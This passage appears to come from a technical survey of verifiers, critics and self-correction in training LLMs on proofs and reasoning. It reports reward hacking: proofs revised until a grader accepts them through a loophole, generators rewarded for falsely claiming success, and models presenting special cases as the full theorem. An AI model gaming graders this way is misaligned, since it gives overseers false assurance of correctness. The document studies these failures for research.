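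"Right" in this table means that the verifier judged the proof to be right. If the verifier misses a fault, a generator that wrongly claims success gets the full reward, and one that admits the fault loses some of the reward.

It isn't clear how much the self-assessment contributes. In *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026) trained a proof-writing model at NVIDIA with largely the same reward but gave the self-assessment no weight. The model still improved quickly, both in training reward and in GPT-5.5's grades on separate problems. They did not test a version that included the self-assessment.

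### Labelling new proofs without people

As the generator improves, its errors become subtler, and the verifier needs new labelled proofs to keep up. DeepSeek first gave its annotators several of the verifier's analyses to work from, and then automated the whole process:

1. The verifier analyses a proof *n* times independently.
2. The meta-verifier checks each analysis that reports a fault *m* times. The analysis counts as valid if most of the checks confirm it.
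3. If at least *k* valid analyses give the lowest score that any analysis gave, that score becomes the label.
4. If no analysis contains a confirmed fault, the label is 1. DeepSeek discards the remaining proofs or sends them to experts.

Suppose the verifier analyses the divisibility proof eight times, and two confirmed reports of a fault are enough to label the proof 0. Five analyses approve the proof, two report the missing factor of 3, and one makes the false claim about 8. The meta-verifier confirms the two reports of the missing factor and rejects the claim about 8, so the proof gets the label 0. A majority vote would have labelled it correct. The procedure relies on the fact that checking a reported fault is easier than finding one.

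This pipeline replaced human labels entirely in the last two rounds of training. Shao and colleagues say that its labels agreed well with expert judgements, but they give no figure. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) give figures for a simpler method in *ProofVerifier*. They kept a label only if five judgements from three models all agreed, and then had people check samples from each batch of proofs. Even though the models had agreed on every label, 12 of the 30 batches failed the human check. In the 18 that passed, people agreed with 94.3% of the labels on average. The method had no meta-verification and used models from 2025, so DeepSeek's labels could well be better.

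Running the verifier repeatedly works well for faults that it sometimes catches. If each analysis has a 10% chance of catching a fault, 64 independent analyses will all miss it only about 0.1% of the time. But if the verifier can't detect the fault at all, *DeepSeekMath-V2*'s labelling rule will mark the proof as correct, and training on that label would penalise any later version of the verifier that did detect the fault.

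*Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) analyses this problem for systems that accept an answer only if it passes every check. When checks are independent, each one multiplies the odds that an accepted answer is right by the same factor, which is the rate at which a check passes right answers divided by the rate at which it passes wrong ones. When checks tend to miss the same errors, most of the errors that get past the early checks also get past the later ones.

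In an invented example, half the proofs are correct. A single check passes 90% of the correct proofs and 30% of the wrong ones. The table compares independent checks with checks that share a blind spot, where the same tenth of the wrong proofs passes every check.

| Number of checks a proof must pass | Odds that it is right, independent checks | Odds with a shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 to 1 | 3 to 1 |
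| 3 | 27 to 1 | 6.6 to 1 |
| 4 | 81 to 1 | 6.4 to 1 |
| 10 | 59,049 to 1 | 3.5 to 1 |

If the critic has a blind spot, the odds that an accepted proof is correct fall after the third check, because each further check rejects more correct proofs and hardly any incorrect ones. Meta-verification reduces the loss of correct proofs by discarding baseless objections to them, but it doesn't fix the blind spot.

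Some bad proofs get past a verifier because they prove a different statement from the one posed. *QED* (2026), which describes a system of several models for open mathematical problems, reports that models sometimes changed a quantifier or proved only a special case and presented the result as the original theorem. Every step of such a proof can be valid, so a verifier also has to compare the statement proved with the original problem.

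### Results, and who graded them

For the hardest problems, DeepSeek's final model wrote 64 proofs and checked each one 64 times. It then rewrote the best proofs using the faults it had found, and repeated this for up to 16 rounds or until a proof passed all 64 checks. Mathematicians graded the highest-scoring proofs:

| Competition | Result |
|---|---|
| International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) 2025 | 5 of 6 problems solved |
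| China Mathematical Olympiad 2024 | 4 of 6 solved, and part of another |
| Putnam 2024, for North American undergraduates | 118 of 120 points |

The first two are gold-medal scores, and the highest human score on that Putnam was 90. The graders were DeepSeek's own experts rather than the competitions' graders, but their judgement didn't depend on the verifier.

The system's own verifier graded two other sets of results. In the first, DeepSeekMath-V2 beat GPT-5-Thinking-High and Gemini 2.5 Pro in every category on single attempts at 91 problems at the level of a Chinese school competition. In the second, its proofs of 31 problems shortlisted for the 2024 IMO scored higher after more rounds of self-correction. DeepSeekMath-V2 had an advantage in the first comparison because it, unlike the other models, was trained to satisfy earlier versions of this verifier. Some of the improvement in the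 second could come from proofs becoming more acceptable to the verifier without becoming more correct.

Automatic grading may also have inflated DeepSeekMath-V2's score on the harder half of IMO-ProofBench, a set of olympiad-style problems. DeepSeek's experts graded the model's proofs, and *Escaping the Cognitive Well* (Dang, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives its score as 61.9%. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) reports an average of 73.8 for the same model from an automatic grader, though possibly on different proofs. That grader, DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, was built with techniques from DeepSeekMath-V2, according to *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025).

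### A test at the 2026 olympiad

NVIDIA's system, which uses a similar search, received 30 of 42 points from the official graders at IMO 2026, one above the gold-medal cutoff. Its verifier had estimated about 32, as did a later jury of three models from other companies. The whole difference came from Problems 3 and 6, and Moshkov and colleagues attribute it to "a shared blind spot in model-based verification". The error was small, however. The other four problems account for 28 points, so the models gave these two proofs about 4 of 14 possible points, and the official graders gave them 2. The search also continued on both problems until time ran out, which suggests the verifier never fully accepted either proof.

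A separate audit of 300 proofs gives a better idea of what strict checking can do. The submitted system had two specialised versions of the model each judge every proof eight times, and accepted a proof only if all 16 judgements gave it full marks. The audit compares this rule with others, treating the jury's grades as correct.

| Rule for accepting a proof | Wrong proofs accepted | Right proofs rejected |
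|---|---|---|
| General-purpose model, 8 of 8 judgements | 31.6% | 22.8% |
| Best single specialist at catching errors, 8 of 8 | 4.5% | 69.1% |
| Both specialists, 16 of 16 | 1.1% | 81.3% |
| Both specialists, at least 14 of 16 | 17.0% | 59.4% |
| Both specialists, at least 12 of 16 | 25.4% | 30.9% |

The audit set was chosen to include many difficult, high-scoring proofs, so these rates would differ on ordinary proofs. Rejecting four out of five correct proofs is tolerable in a search, because a rejected proof stays in the pool and can still be revised or submitted. If the same rule were used as a training reward, most correct proofs would not receive full credit.

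The strictest rule still accepted two proofs that the jury did not give full marks. One had only a minor slip. The other relied on an invalid symmetry argument, and a counterexample disproves its conclusion. The jury gave this second proof 0, although both specialists and the general-purpose model had given it full marks in all 24 judgements. Since the jury models came from other developers, this disagreement suggests that a critic from a different model family can find faults that more samples from the same family would miss.

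Revising a proof to satisfy a grader can also make the grader's mistakes more common. Dang and colleagues describe a "cognitive well", in which repeated revision leads to a wrong proof that the system's grader accepts. They cite an earlier system tested on 30 hard problems. For 28 of them, it produced a proof that its own grader gave full marks five times in a row, but most of these proofs were completely wrong. They traced the failure to a loophole in the grader's instructions.

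### Other ways to check an objection

Dang and colleagues check an objection by turning the disputed step into a separate problem. For the divisibility proof, the missing statement is that *p*² − 1 is divisible by 3 for every prime *p* greater than 3. Fresh copies of the solver try to prove this statement and its negation without seeing the original proof, so the proof's plausible wording can't influence them. A proof of the statement fills the gap, while a proof of the negation shows that the objection was fatal. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the full system scored 87.6% on the harder half of IMO-ProofBench at about $9 per problem, compared with their estimate of up to $3,000 per problem for DeepSeekMath-V2's search. The comparison is uneven because their system uses a newer model and its score came from an automatic grader.

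Developers can also write down in advance what each proof must contain. In *QED-Nano*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) object that DeepSeek's method is expensive, hard to reproduce and reliant on human judgement at several stages. They had Gemini 3 Pro write a marking scheme for every training problem, listing points for intermediate results, errors that earn no credit, and specific deductions. A small model then applied the schemes to give the reward. A scheme for the divisibility problem could reserve points for the factor of 3, so the grader wouldn't have to notice the omission unaided. Their 4-billion-parameter model scored 40% on IMO-ProofBench, and 57% with extra computation for each problem. The approach still depends partly on DeepSeek's design, because the model first learned to write proofs by imitating DeepSeekMath-V2.

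A third approach makes the critic's explanation simple enough for a program to check. *OmniVerifier-M1* (2026), which judges images, has the critic draw a box around each fault, and a fixed rule scores the boxes. For mathematics, *LeanPRM* (2026) takes its labels from Lean, a programming language in which a proof compiles only if every step is valid. The critic labels each step of a written proof and then gives a verdict, and it gets no reward if the two contradict each other. Lean doesn't share a language model's blind spots, but it can only check the formal version of a proof, so another model still has to confirm that the written steps match the formal version.

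## One model as both reasoner and critic

Most of the critics described so far have their own weights and training. A model can also criticise its own reasoning, either by writing critiques as it goes or by reading the finished trace under a new prompt. Both roles then share the same weights, so training either role also changes the other.

### Why share the weights

Using one model as both reasoner and critic removes the need for a stronger teacher. This matters most to a developer training the best model available, who has no better model to use as a critic. Labels and frozen critics also go out of date as the reasoner changes, but a shared critic should keep up because it learns from the same updates.

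Using one model as both reasoner and critic is also more efficient than using two. In *Stepwise Think-Critique*, Xu, Lan and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters to criticise each of its own steps. The critiques made its output 44% longer, but they estimate that it still needs 28% less computation and 49% less memory than the same model paired with a separate critic of equal size.

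Practice at criticism may improve the reasoning too. *Critique-Coder* (2025) mixed ordinary programming problems with tasks that rewarded the model for correctly judging whether a solution was right. The 4-billion-parameter version scored 59.0 on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, 2.4 points higher than with ordinary reinforcement learning. On four logic tasks, the average advantage was 4.0 points. Training on critique tasks alone gave worse results than ordinary training, so they can supplement problem-solving practice but not replace it.

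The first risk is that the critic shares the reasoner's blind spots. If a model does not connect new cycle lanes with a rise in cycling, prompting it to act as a critic will not necessarily make it do so. In one trace from Xu and colleagues' model, a step equates 3 megaparsecs with 3,000 parsecs instead of 3 million, and the critique that follows approves the step.

The second risk is that the trace biases the model when it reviews its own reasoning. Wan and colleagues found that a model with a strong initial preference was harder to persuade of another answer, and a model that has just argued for an answer probably prefers it. Reviewing the trace in a new context could reduce this bias, but it would not give the model knowledge it lacks.

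### Correcting an error only when someone else made it

Early results were discouraging. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023), Huang and colleagues found that models could not correct their own reasoning without outside feedback and sometimes gave worse answers after trying. A model that failed might have lacked the necessary knowledge, or had it but not used it.

To separate these explanations, Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, showed models the same error in two places. In one condition the error was in the user's message. In the other it was in the model's own unfinished reply, and the model continued from there. The self-correction blind spot compares how often the model then reached the right answer:

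$$\text{blind spot} = 1 - \frac{\text{accuracy after its own error}}{\text{accuracy after the user's error}}$$

A model's blind spot is the relative drop in its recovery rate when an error is its own rather than the user's. For example, a model that recovers from 80% of the user's errors and 20% of its own has a blind spot of 75%. The test used 286 trivial questions, 1,313 school maths problems with an inserted mistake, and 448 harder problems with genuine mistakes from another language model. The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 models that do not write long reasoning before they answer.

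In one example, a user asks for 1 + 1 and suggests 3, and the model explains that the answer is 2. When the model's own reply already contains "The answer is 3", it ends the reply without correcting the error. The user's message, however, calls for a response, while a model that has given an answer can stop, and nobody has asked it to check. Tsui acknowledges that the design cannot separate the effect of who made the error from the effect of where it appears in the conversation. The blind spot therefore shows how rarely these models correct themselves unprompted, but not how well they would do as critics when told to look for faults.

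When Tsui added the word "Wait" after the error to make the model continue, the average blind spot fell by 89.3%. The table shows how often models reached the right answer after an error in their own text.

| Model | No reasoning | With "Wait" added | Reasoning counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 56.7% | 90.2% | 90.8% (DeepSeek-R1) |
| Qwen3-14B | 11.7% | 86.8% | 84.3% (thinking mode) |
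| Qwen3-32B | 4.5% | 79.3% | 89.4% (thinking mode) |

Models usually had the knowledge they needed, then, at least for planted errors. But "wait" is still not a reliable sign of reconsideration in ordinary traces, where Scalena and colleagues found that models often recheck an answer without changing it.

### What training changed

Tsui traces the blind spot to training data. In typical collections of example answers, the median example contains no words of self-correction such as "wait" or "however". In two collections of reasoning traces, the medians were 30 and 170. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 reasoning traces reduced its blind spot by 76%. More than 98% of these traces came from outside mathematics, yet the blind spot shrank on the maths problems too, so self-checking seems to carry over between subjects.

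A model can have only a small blind spot for its own errors and still be a poor critic. On the hardest problems, the fine-tuned model recovered from 23% of its own errors and 30% of the user's, so it failed to recover from most errors of either kind.

Reasoning models had little or no blind spot on average, though DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B recovered from 91% of a user's errors on the trivial questions but only 46% of its own. Still, the 2023 result no longer describes reasoning models on problems with checkable answers. Outcome rewards reinforced checking in these models, as they did in R1-Zero. Nobody has shown that the same training makes a model look for objections to an argument without a checkable answer.

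Tsui also compared a model's internal activations in the two conditions and found that they differed consistently. In two models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, shifting the activations towards the user condition made the models correct more of their own errors, without any change to the text. Adding "Wait" barely moved the activations in that direction, so it must work in some other way.

The results for natural errors are less encouraging. Tsui collected mistakes that models had made and left uncorrected, then presented each one to the models as external input. They caught between 4.3% and 10.8% of them. Tsui treats this as a lower bound on the share of errors that the models had the knowledge to fix. The low rate also suggests that hiding who wrote a trace does little by itself to help a model critique its own reasoning.

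### Faults a model recognises but does not state

A critic can also detect a flaw and leave it out of its critique. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to write critiques, mainly of summaries. They compared each model's ability to tell good outputs from flawed ones with its ability to name the flaws. Their measurements suggested that even large models can detect some flaws that they can't or don't describe.

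Given this gap, a low score from a shared critic may be informative even without a valid objection, because the model may have detected a fault without describing it. But the policy can't use a score alone to revise its work, and meta-verification would reject the critique as baseless.

### Two explanations for missed errors

One explanation is that a model reviewing its work in the session that produced it sees all its earlier decisions and may defend them. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) tested this with Claude Opus 4.6. The model wrote 30 pieces of work (code, tutorials and presentation scripts), and five errors were planted in each. The same model then reviewed them under four conditions, and a program matched its findings to the planted errors. The last column shows how often the reviewer found a planted omission of something important, the error closest to an ignored counter-argument.

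| What the reviewer sees | Precision | F1 | Omissions found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full session | 26.2% | 27.1% | 20% |
| Full session and its own first review | 21.0% | 21.7% | 14% |
| New session with the original request and the work | 27.4% | 23.8% | 13% |
| New session with only the work | 31.5% | 28.6% | 19% |

A review in a new session clearly beat a second review in the old session (p = 0.004), but it did not clearly beat a single review in the old session (p = 0.26). Song had claimed the second advantage too in the first version of the paper, when the difference was significant (p = 0.043), but later excluded one run because its records could not be verified. The new session also came first in only one of three runs.

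Language complicates the comparison because reviewers in new sessions wrote in English and those in old sessions wrote in Korean, while the matching program compared both with Korean notes. The errors were also planted, so the old session presumably contained no reasoning that had led to them. The review might be more biased in a session where the model's own reasoning had produced the error.

Running the critic in a new session solves only part of the problem, because the trace it reads contains the argument for the answer. Hiding the trace would remove that influence, but the critic could no longer tell whether the reasoning had dealt with an objection. Developers could instead have the model list objections from the question and answer alone, then check in another session whether the trace answers them. Neither Song nor Tsui tested this arrangement.

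The other explanation, proposed by Li (2026) in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, is that stronger models make fewer but "deeper" errors, such as misunderstanding the problem, which are harder to correct than slips in arithmetic. In the paper's experiment, three older models attempted 500 school maths problems and then tried to correct their wrong answers.

| Model | Accuracy | Wrong answers corrected | 95% interval |
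|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat | 94.0% | 5 of 30 (16.7%) | 6–35% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 70.4% | 43 of 148 (29.1%) | 22–37% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 66.4% | 45 of 168 (26.8%) | 20–34% |

DeepSeek-Chat, the strongest model, corrected the smallest share of its errors, but three more corrections would have brought it level with GPT-3.5. Each model also tried to correct only the problems it had got wrong, and the few that DeepSeek-Chat missed were probably harder. Any mistakes in the answer key would also make up a larger share of its 30 errors than of the other models' errors. Calculation errors accounted for 62% of GPT-3.5's mistakes and 22% of DeepSeek-Chat's, which fits the hypothesis, but the models classified their own mistakes.

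The experiment shows that noticing an error and fixing it are different skills. GPT-3.5 called 82% of its wrong solutions incorrect and Claude 3 Haiku only 10%, yet the two models corrected about the same share of these errors. We can infer little about GPT-3.5's judgement from the 82% figure, though, because the test included only wrong solutions, so a model that rejected everything would have scored 100%.

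Saunders and colleagues also found that larger models' outputs were harder to criticise, but on most of their tasks, larger models were still better than smaller ones at criticising their own outputs. When one model is both reasoner and critic, subtler errors in its reasoning may therefore slow its improvement as a critic without reversing it.

### Training both roles together

Neither Song nor Li trained the models. The designs below do, and they differ mainly in what the critic's reward depends on.

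*Fixing Distribution Shifts of LLM Self-Critique via On-Policy Self-Play Training* (Bao, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes SCOP, a method that trains the critic on the current model's own attempts, so it practises on the errors it will meet. Other methods often use errors that people inserted or that an earlier version of the model made. SCOP rewards the reasoning for its result. To score a critique, it samples several corrections that follow the critique and uses the share that succeed, which is more informative than the single success or failure that CTRL uses. If three of eight corrections were right, for example, the success rate would be 0.375. A separate rule penalises invented faults.

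SCOP beat the best alternative method by 5.40 points with DeepSeek-Math-7B and by 3.66 with Qwen2.5-7B. Because the same model writes the critique and the correction, a rising success rate can come from better critiques or from better problem-solving. A critique that reveals the answer would also score well, as it would with a separate critic.

Stepwise Think-Critique puts the two roles in a single text. After each step, the model writes a short critique and marks the step as correct or incorrect. It first learned the format from 5,056 examples with critiques by GPT-5, so this design did use a stronger teacher. During reinforcement learning, the critic earned a reward only for its last mark:

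$$R_{\text{crit}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{the last mark matches the answer key} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The resulting advantage applies to every critique in the trace. Suppose a 50-step solution goes wrong at step 12, and the critic approves every step but rejects the final answer. The critic receives the full reward, and training can reinforce its mistaken approval of step 12. The method can still work on average, because a critic that catches the error at step 12 is more likely to reject the final answer.

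The judgements of single steps did improve. The table compares the trained model with versions from earlier in the process and versions trained without the critique reward. The labels for answers came from an answer key, and GPT-5-mini labelled the steps.

| Version | Wrong answers caught | Right answers accepted | Wrong steps caught | Right steps accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After imitating GPT-5's critiques | 11.4% | 98.8% | 31.1% | 94.3% |
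| Reinforcement learning, no critique reward | 21.2% | 95.7% | 31.6% | 93.9% |
| Reinforcement learning with critique reward | 42.6% | 89.8% | 57.3% | 85.1% |

The final critic still missed more than half of the wrong answers. These rates also leave out the 22% of traces that had no readable final verdict, mostly because the traces were too long.

Xu and colleagues report an average F1 of 67.4 for steps across five test sets, where each set's F1 is the harmonic mean of the two rates for steps. The best of seven separate critics scored slightly lower, at 65.9. But the shared critic had advantages. It had written all the traces, their steps were shorter than most of the other critics were built for, and it had learned from GPT-5 before GPT-5-mini graded it.

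This version of F1 also doesn't show how many objections were false. Only about a fifth of the steps were wrong, so a modest false-alarm rate on the correct steps produced about as many false objections as true ones. By the published counts, GPT-5-mini's labels supported only 49% of the critic's objections. On the AIME problems, Claude Opus 4.7 labelled 10.1% of steps as wrong, compared with GPT-5-mini's 19.2%, and Opus's labels supported only about 27% of the objections. F1 was nearly the same with both judges (71.0 and 71.4).

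The critiques did not noticeably help the model solve problems. Its accuracy was 48.4% when it wrote critiques and 48.5% when a different prompt turned them off. Both figures are higher than the original model's 41.2%, but Xu and colleagues do not give the accuracy of the version trained without the critique reward, so ordinary reinforcement learning could explain the gain. In a further experiment, they used the marks to reward each reasoning step. Average single-attempt accuracy rose by 1.2 points, but the share of problems solved at least once in eight attempts fell by 0.5 points, and they do not count the overall result as a robust gain.

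The two roles can also interfere with each other. Learning to write critiques by imitation lowered the model's accuracy by 2.1 points. Later training alternated between the two rewards every 40 steps to limit conflicts.

### Self-judgement without a reward

In *StraTA*, Xue, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave the critic no reward. They trained agents on tasks such as finding a product in an online shop. The agent writes a strategy, acts on it, and then reads the record of the whole episode. It flags each action that neither followed the strategy nor helped it succeed, and each flag lowers that action's reward by 0.1.

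Over the first 50 training steps, the agent's agreement with GPT-5.5's judgements of the same actions rose from 72.6% to 90.1%, and the share of sound actions that it wrongly flagged fell from about 30% to 9%. The flags seem to have become more reliable even though their precision barely changed, from 80.3% to 80.9%. Precision tends to fall when faults become rarer, and the published rates imply that the share of faulty actions halved, from about 62% to 31%.

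This is the best evidence here that a shared critic can keep pace with the reasoner, since the agent became a better judge just by learning the task. But the two measurements used different episodes, and part of the improvement may have come from a more competent agent producing episodes that are easier to judge. The agent also judges after seeing how its environment responded to each action, a record that a critic reading an argument about cycle lanes doesn't have.

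The size of the penalty affected success on the shopping task. With a 3-billion-parameter model, the success rate was 64.6% without self-judgement, 73.4% with a penalty of 0.1, and 61.8% with a penalty of 1.0. On household tasks, the three success rates were within two points of each other. Xue and colleagues attribute the drop at the larger penalty to relying too much on the model's judgement, and training that relies on it entirely can collapse.

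### Degrees of independence

A critic can be separated from the reasoner to different degrees. The table lists four, with the main evidence for each.

| Critic | What it shares with the reasoner | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Same context | Weights and everything written so far | Caught 42.6% of wrong answers in Stepwise Think-Critique; a second review in the same session added false alarms |
| Fresh context | Weights | Better than a second review in the same session, but not clearly better than a first |
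| Separate weights, same family | Much of the earlier training | Critique-RL's critic raised accuracy on MATH from 45.7% to 58.4%; NVIDIA's verifiers unanimously accepted a false proof |
| Different family | Possibly some training data | A jury from other developers rejected that proof, but overrated two others much as NVIDIA's verifier had |

No study has given all four critics the same natural errors, so these results don't show how much each degree of separation adds. The evidence is weakest for the step from shared to separate weights. DeepSeek's verifier judged proofs better than the generators that wrote them, but it had also been specially trained. Xu and colleagues found no disadvantage from sharing weights, but their setup favoured the shared critic.

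The case for using a critic from a different model family is stronger, because models with different training should be less likely to miss the same errors. But disagreement alone does not show that the outside critic is right. GPT-5-mini and Claude Opus 4.7 come from different developers, and one flagged almost twice as many steps as the other in the same traces. Some of that difference must reflect stricter standards or mistakes.

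A fresh context is easy to start, so developers have little reason to ask for a second review in the original one. They could use the shared critic on every trace and have a model from another family check a random sample. If people then confirmed the faults that only the outside model found, those faults would give a minimum estimate of how much the shared critic misses. Repeating the check during training would show whether the critic was missing more over time.

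## Rewarding confidence that builds during the reasoning

Gai and colleagues tried to discourage premature commitment without a critic that reads the trace. During training, their method, progressive confidence shaping, tests how early in each response the policy could give the correct answer and raises the advantage of responses in which that ability grew over the course of the response.

### How the adjustment works

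The method uses truncation probing with six cuts, at 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of the trace. At each cut the policy gives ten forced answers, and the share that are correct is *c*. A fixed set of weights, the scoring vector, turns the six shares into one number, which the method subtracts from the advantage of every token in the response:

$$P = \eta \sum_{k=1}^{6} w_k c_k, \qquad w = (0.5,\ 0.3,\ 0.1,\ -0.1,\ -0.3,\ -0.5), \qquad \tilde{A} = A - P$$

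The coefficient η sets the strength of the adjustment. The method subtracts *P* from the advantage, so a negative *P* raises it. Suppose the shares are 0.12, 0.25, 0.30, 0.60, 0.90 and 0.99. The first three cuts contribute 0.165 and the last three contribute −0.825. With η at 1, *P* is −0.66 and the advantage rises by 0.66.

| Trajectory | Share correct at each cut | *P* with η = 1 |
|---|---|---|
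| Right throughout | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0 |
| Wrong throughout | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| Rising | 0.12, 0.25, 0.30, 0.60, 0.90, 0.99 | −0.66 |
| Falling | 0.99, 0.90, 0.60, 0.30, 0.25, 0.12 | +0.66 |
| Steady climb | 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 1 | −0.70 |
| Sudden jump halfway | 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 | −0.90 |

The weights add up to zero, so a trace that is right from the start gets the same adjustment as one that is wrong from start to finish. A flat trajectory only misses out on a bonus, although Gai and colleagues describe the method as penalizing premature confidence. A trace gets a penalty only if the policy loses a correct answer as it reasons. A sudden jump in confidence gets a larger bonus than a steady climb, which is probably a good thing because Scalena and colleagues found that confidence usually jumps.

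Sampling ten answers at each of six cuts adds 60 short generations per trace. Gai and colleagues sampled answers this way only for Countdown, a number puzzle. For mathematics and science, they read the probability of the correct answer directly from the model's output at each cut.

They stress that one scoring vector worked everywhere without tuning, but the coefficient η ranged from 0.01 on hard Countdown to 1.0 for the smallest mathematics model. At 0.01, the largest possible bonus is 0.009, far smaller than ordinary advantages of around 1. The bonus can still matter when all eight responses to a question are wrong, because GRPO then gives every response an advantage of zero and the bonus is the only training signal.

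At 1.0, the adjustment can outweigh the correctness of the answer. If one response in eight is right, each wrong one has an advantage of −0.38. A wrong response whose forced answers were correct at 60% and 80% gets a bonus of 0.4, so training slightly reinforces a trace that reached the right answer and then moved away from it. Gai and colleagues consider this partial credit a strength of the method because it rewards progress on problems the policy can't yet solve.

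### Results

In Countdown, the model has to combine given numbers to reach a target. For example, it can reach 936 from 467, 55 and 524 by computing 467 + 524 − 55. The easy version uses four numbers up to 10, and the hard version uses four numbers up to 30.

| Task | Model size | Success measured over | Ordinary GRPO | With shaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown, easy | 3B | one attempt | 79.2% | 81.4% |
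| Countdown, hard | 3B | one attempt | 19.1% | 61.1% |
| Multiple-choice science | 1.7B | one attempt | 68.5% | 72.6% |
| Multiple-choice science | 4B | one attempt | 73.9% | 76.8% |
| Multiple-choice science | 8B | one attempt | 71.7% | 77.5% |
| Hard mathematics, 500 problems | 7B | one attempt | 32.2% | 35.1% |
| AIME 2025, 30 problems | 1.5B | 64 attempts | 36.7% | 43.3% |
| HMMT February 2025, 30 problems | 1.5B | 64 attempts | 10.0% | 16.7% |

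The gain on hard Countdown is far larger than the others. An appendix gives the baseline there as about 30% instead of 19.1%, but the gain would still be about 30 points. The two competition gains (HMMT is another American contest) amount to two extra problems each. Gai and colleagues also used HMMT performance to choose which checkpoint of the 1.5B model to report, so HMMT wasn't an independent test. On science, the 8B model gained the most, but its baseline was lower than the 4B model's.

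The share of hard Countdown traces with at least one flaw fell from 93.5% to 45.5%. Most of that drop comes from higher accuracy, because the audit for this task first runs a program that flags any final expression that misses the target. Among traces with correct answers, the share with flaws fell from 23.5% to 9.2%. This second drop is better evidence of improved reasoning, especially since the correct traces presumably included harder puzzles after the change. On science, the share of correct traces with flaws fell from 58.3% to 43.4% for the 1.7B model.

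In an ablation, Gai and colleagues applied the adjustment only to traces with correct answers, which removes the partial credit for wrong ones. Accuracy on hard Countdown still rose by 24.0 points over ordinary GRPO. They conclude that discouraging premature confidence is enough to produce large gains. But a policy can rarely solve these puzzles without reasoning first, so nearly every correct trace starts at 0 and ends at 1, and the resulting bonus also increases the reward for correct answers. Giving every correct trace the same fixed bonus would have separated the two effects, but they don't report such a run.

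Two earlier methods used similar signals. *Optimizing Test-Time Compute via Meta Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2025) rewards each block of reasoning for the progress it makes towards a correct answer. *PACR* (Yoon, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) rewards each step by how much it raises the log-probability of the correct answer. Over three training runs, PACR raised the average accuracy of three models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters by 2.5 to 3.0 points on five mathematics benchmarks. Much of the gain comes from the 30 problems of AIME 2024. Without them, the three models' average gains are 0.6, 0.4 and 2.1 points.

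Yoon and colleagues also tested penalizing weak steps as well as rewarding strong ones. With penalties, the model learned faster at first but levelled off at a lower accuracy than with rewards alone. They think the penalties cut exploration short. If so, that would be a reason to withhold a bonus from flat trajectories instead of penalizing them.

### Whether the method needs labels

Gai and colleagues say that their method uses "no external labels". It doesn't need labels for individual steps or a model to judge them, but the training probes compare each forced answer with the correct one, so the method as tested needs an answer key. GRPO already needs the key in these experiments, but the requirement rules out questions that don't have one, such as the cycle-lane question.

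To measure premature confidence in finished traces, they had used agreement with the model's own final answer, which needs no answer key. They give three reasons for comparing with the correct answer in training instead: deciding whether two algebraic answers are equivalent takes extra code, the existing answer checker can score the probes, and wrong traces can earn partial credit.

Going back to the model's own answer would change nothing for a correct trace, because its final answer *is* the correct one. The two versions differ on wrong traces:

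| Trace | *P*, probes scored by the key | *P*, probes scored by the final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Right throughout | 0 | 0 |
| Climbs steadily to the right answer | −0.70 | −0.70 |
| Wrong throughout, same answer | 0 | 0 |
| Climbs steadily to a wrong answer, never right on the way | 0 | −0.70 |
| Starts right, switches halfway to a wrong answer | +0.90 | −0.90 |

If the bonus were computed without an answer key, the policy would earn it for growing more confident in a wrong answer, and would earn the most for abandoning a correct answer halfway through. The damage may be limited as long as an outcome reward still marks those traces as wrong. Questions with no answer key have no outcome reward, so the policy could earn the full bonus by starting undecided and ending confident in any answer, right or wrong.

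In *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth*, Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025) had some success with the opposite kind of reward, which is also label-free. They found that correct traces tend to approach their own final answer early and stay there, while incorrect ones fluctuate and converge late. They therefore reward early, stable agreement with the final answer, and add a bonus for unusual steps to keep the responses varied. Llama3.2-3B trained this way scored 51.2% on MATH-500, compared with 51.8% when trained with GRPO and an answer key.

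This finding doesn't contradict Gai and colleagues' evidence on flaws, because early agreement can predict a right answer even when the reasoning adds little. But the two methods would push a policy in opposite directions on the same trace. The choice depends on whether the developer wants a signal of correctness or wants reasoning that supports the answer.

### Reasoning utility and reasoning accessibility

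Ordinary outcome rewards can fail to cure premature commitment even on hard problems, where an early guess rarely succeeds. Gai and colleagues found that some checkpoints stopped reasoning altogether during GRPO training on Countdown. Asked to make 406 from 261, 278, 194 and 229, one wrote only "261 + 278 - 229 + 194 = 406", which comes to 504. When told to explain its thinking, such a checkpoint solved 59 of 100 puzzles, while a checkpoint that had kept writing out its reasoning solved 98. The auditor found 169 flaws in the first checkpoint's traces and 2 in the second's, though some of the difference may come from giving the first checkpoint an instruction it had not trained with.

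They explain the pattern with two factors. **Reasoning utility** is how much accuracy a model loses on a task by committing early. They estimate it by training one model with η at +1 and another with η at −1, which rewards early commitment, and taking the difference in accuracy. **Reasoning accessibility** is how readily the model writes traces with rising confidence early in training, before rewards have shaped its behaviour. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen what the model already produces, so if the model almost never reasons its way to an answer on a hard problem, the reward has little to reinforce, however useful such reasoning would be.

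The evidence comes from four Countdown tasks, compared in two pairs. In one pair, the tasks had similar utility, and the one with higher accessibility ended up with less premature confidence. The other pair, the easy and hard versions in the results table, had similar accessibility. The easy version had higher utility and ended up with less premature confidence.

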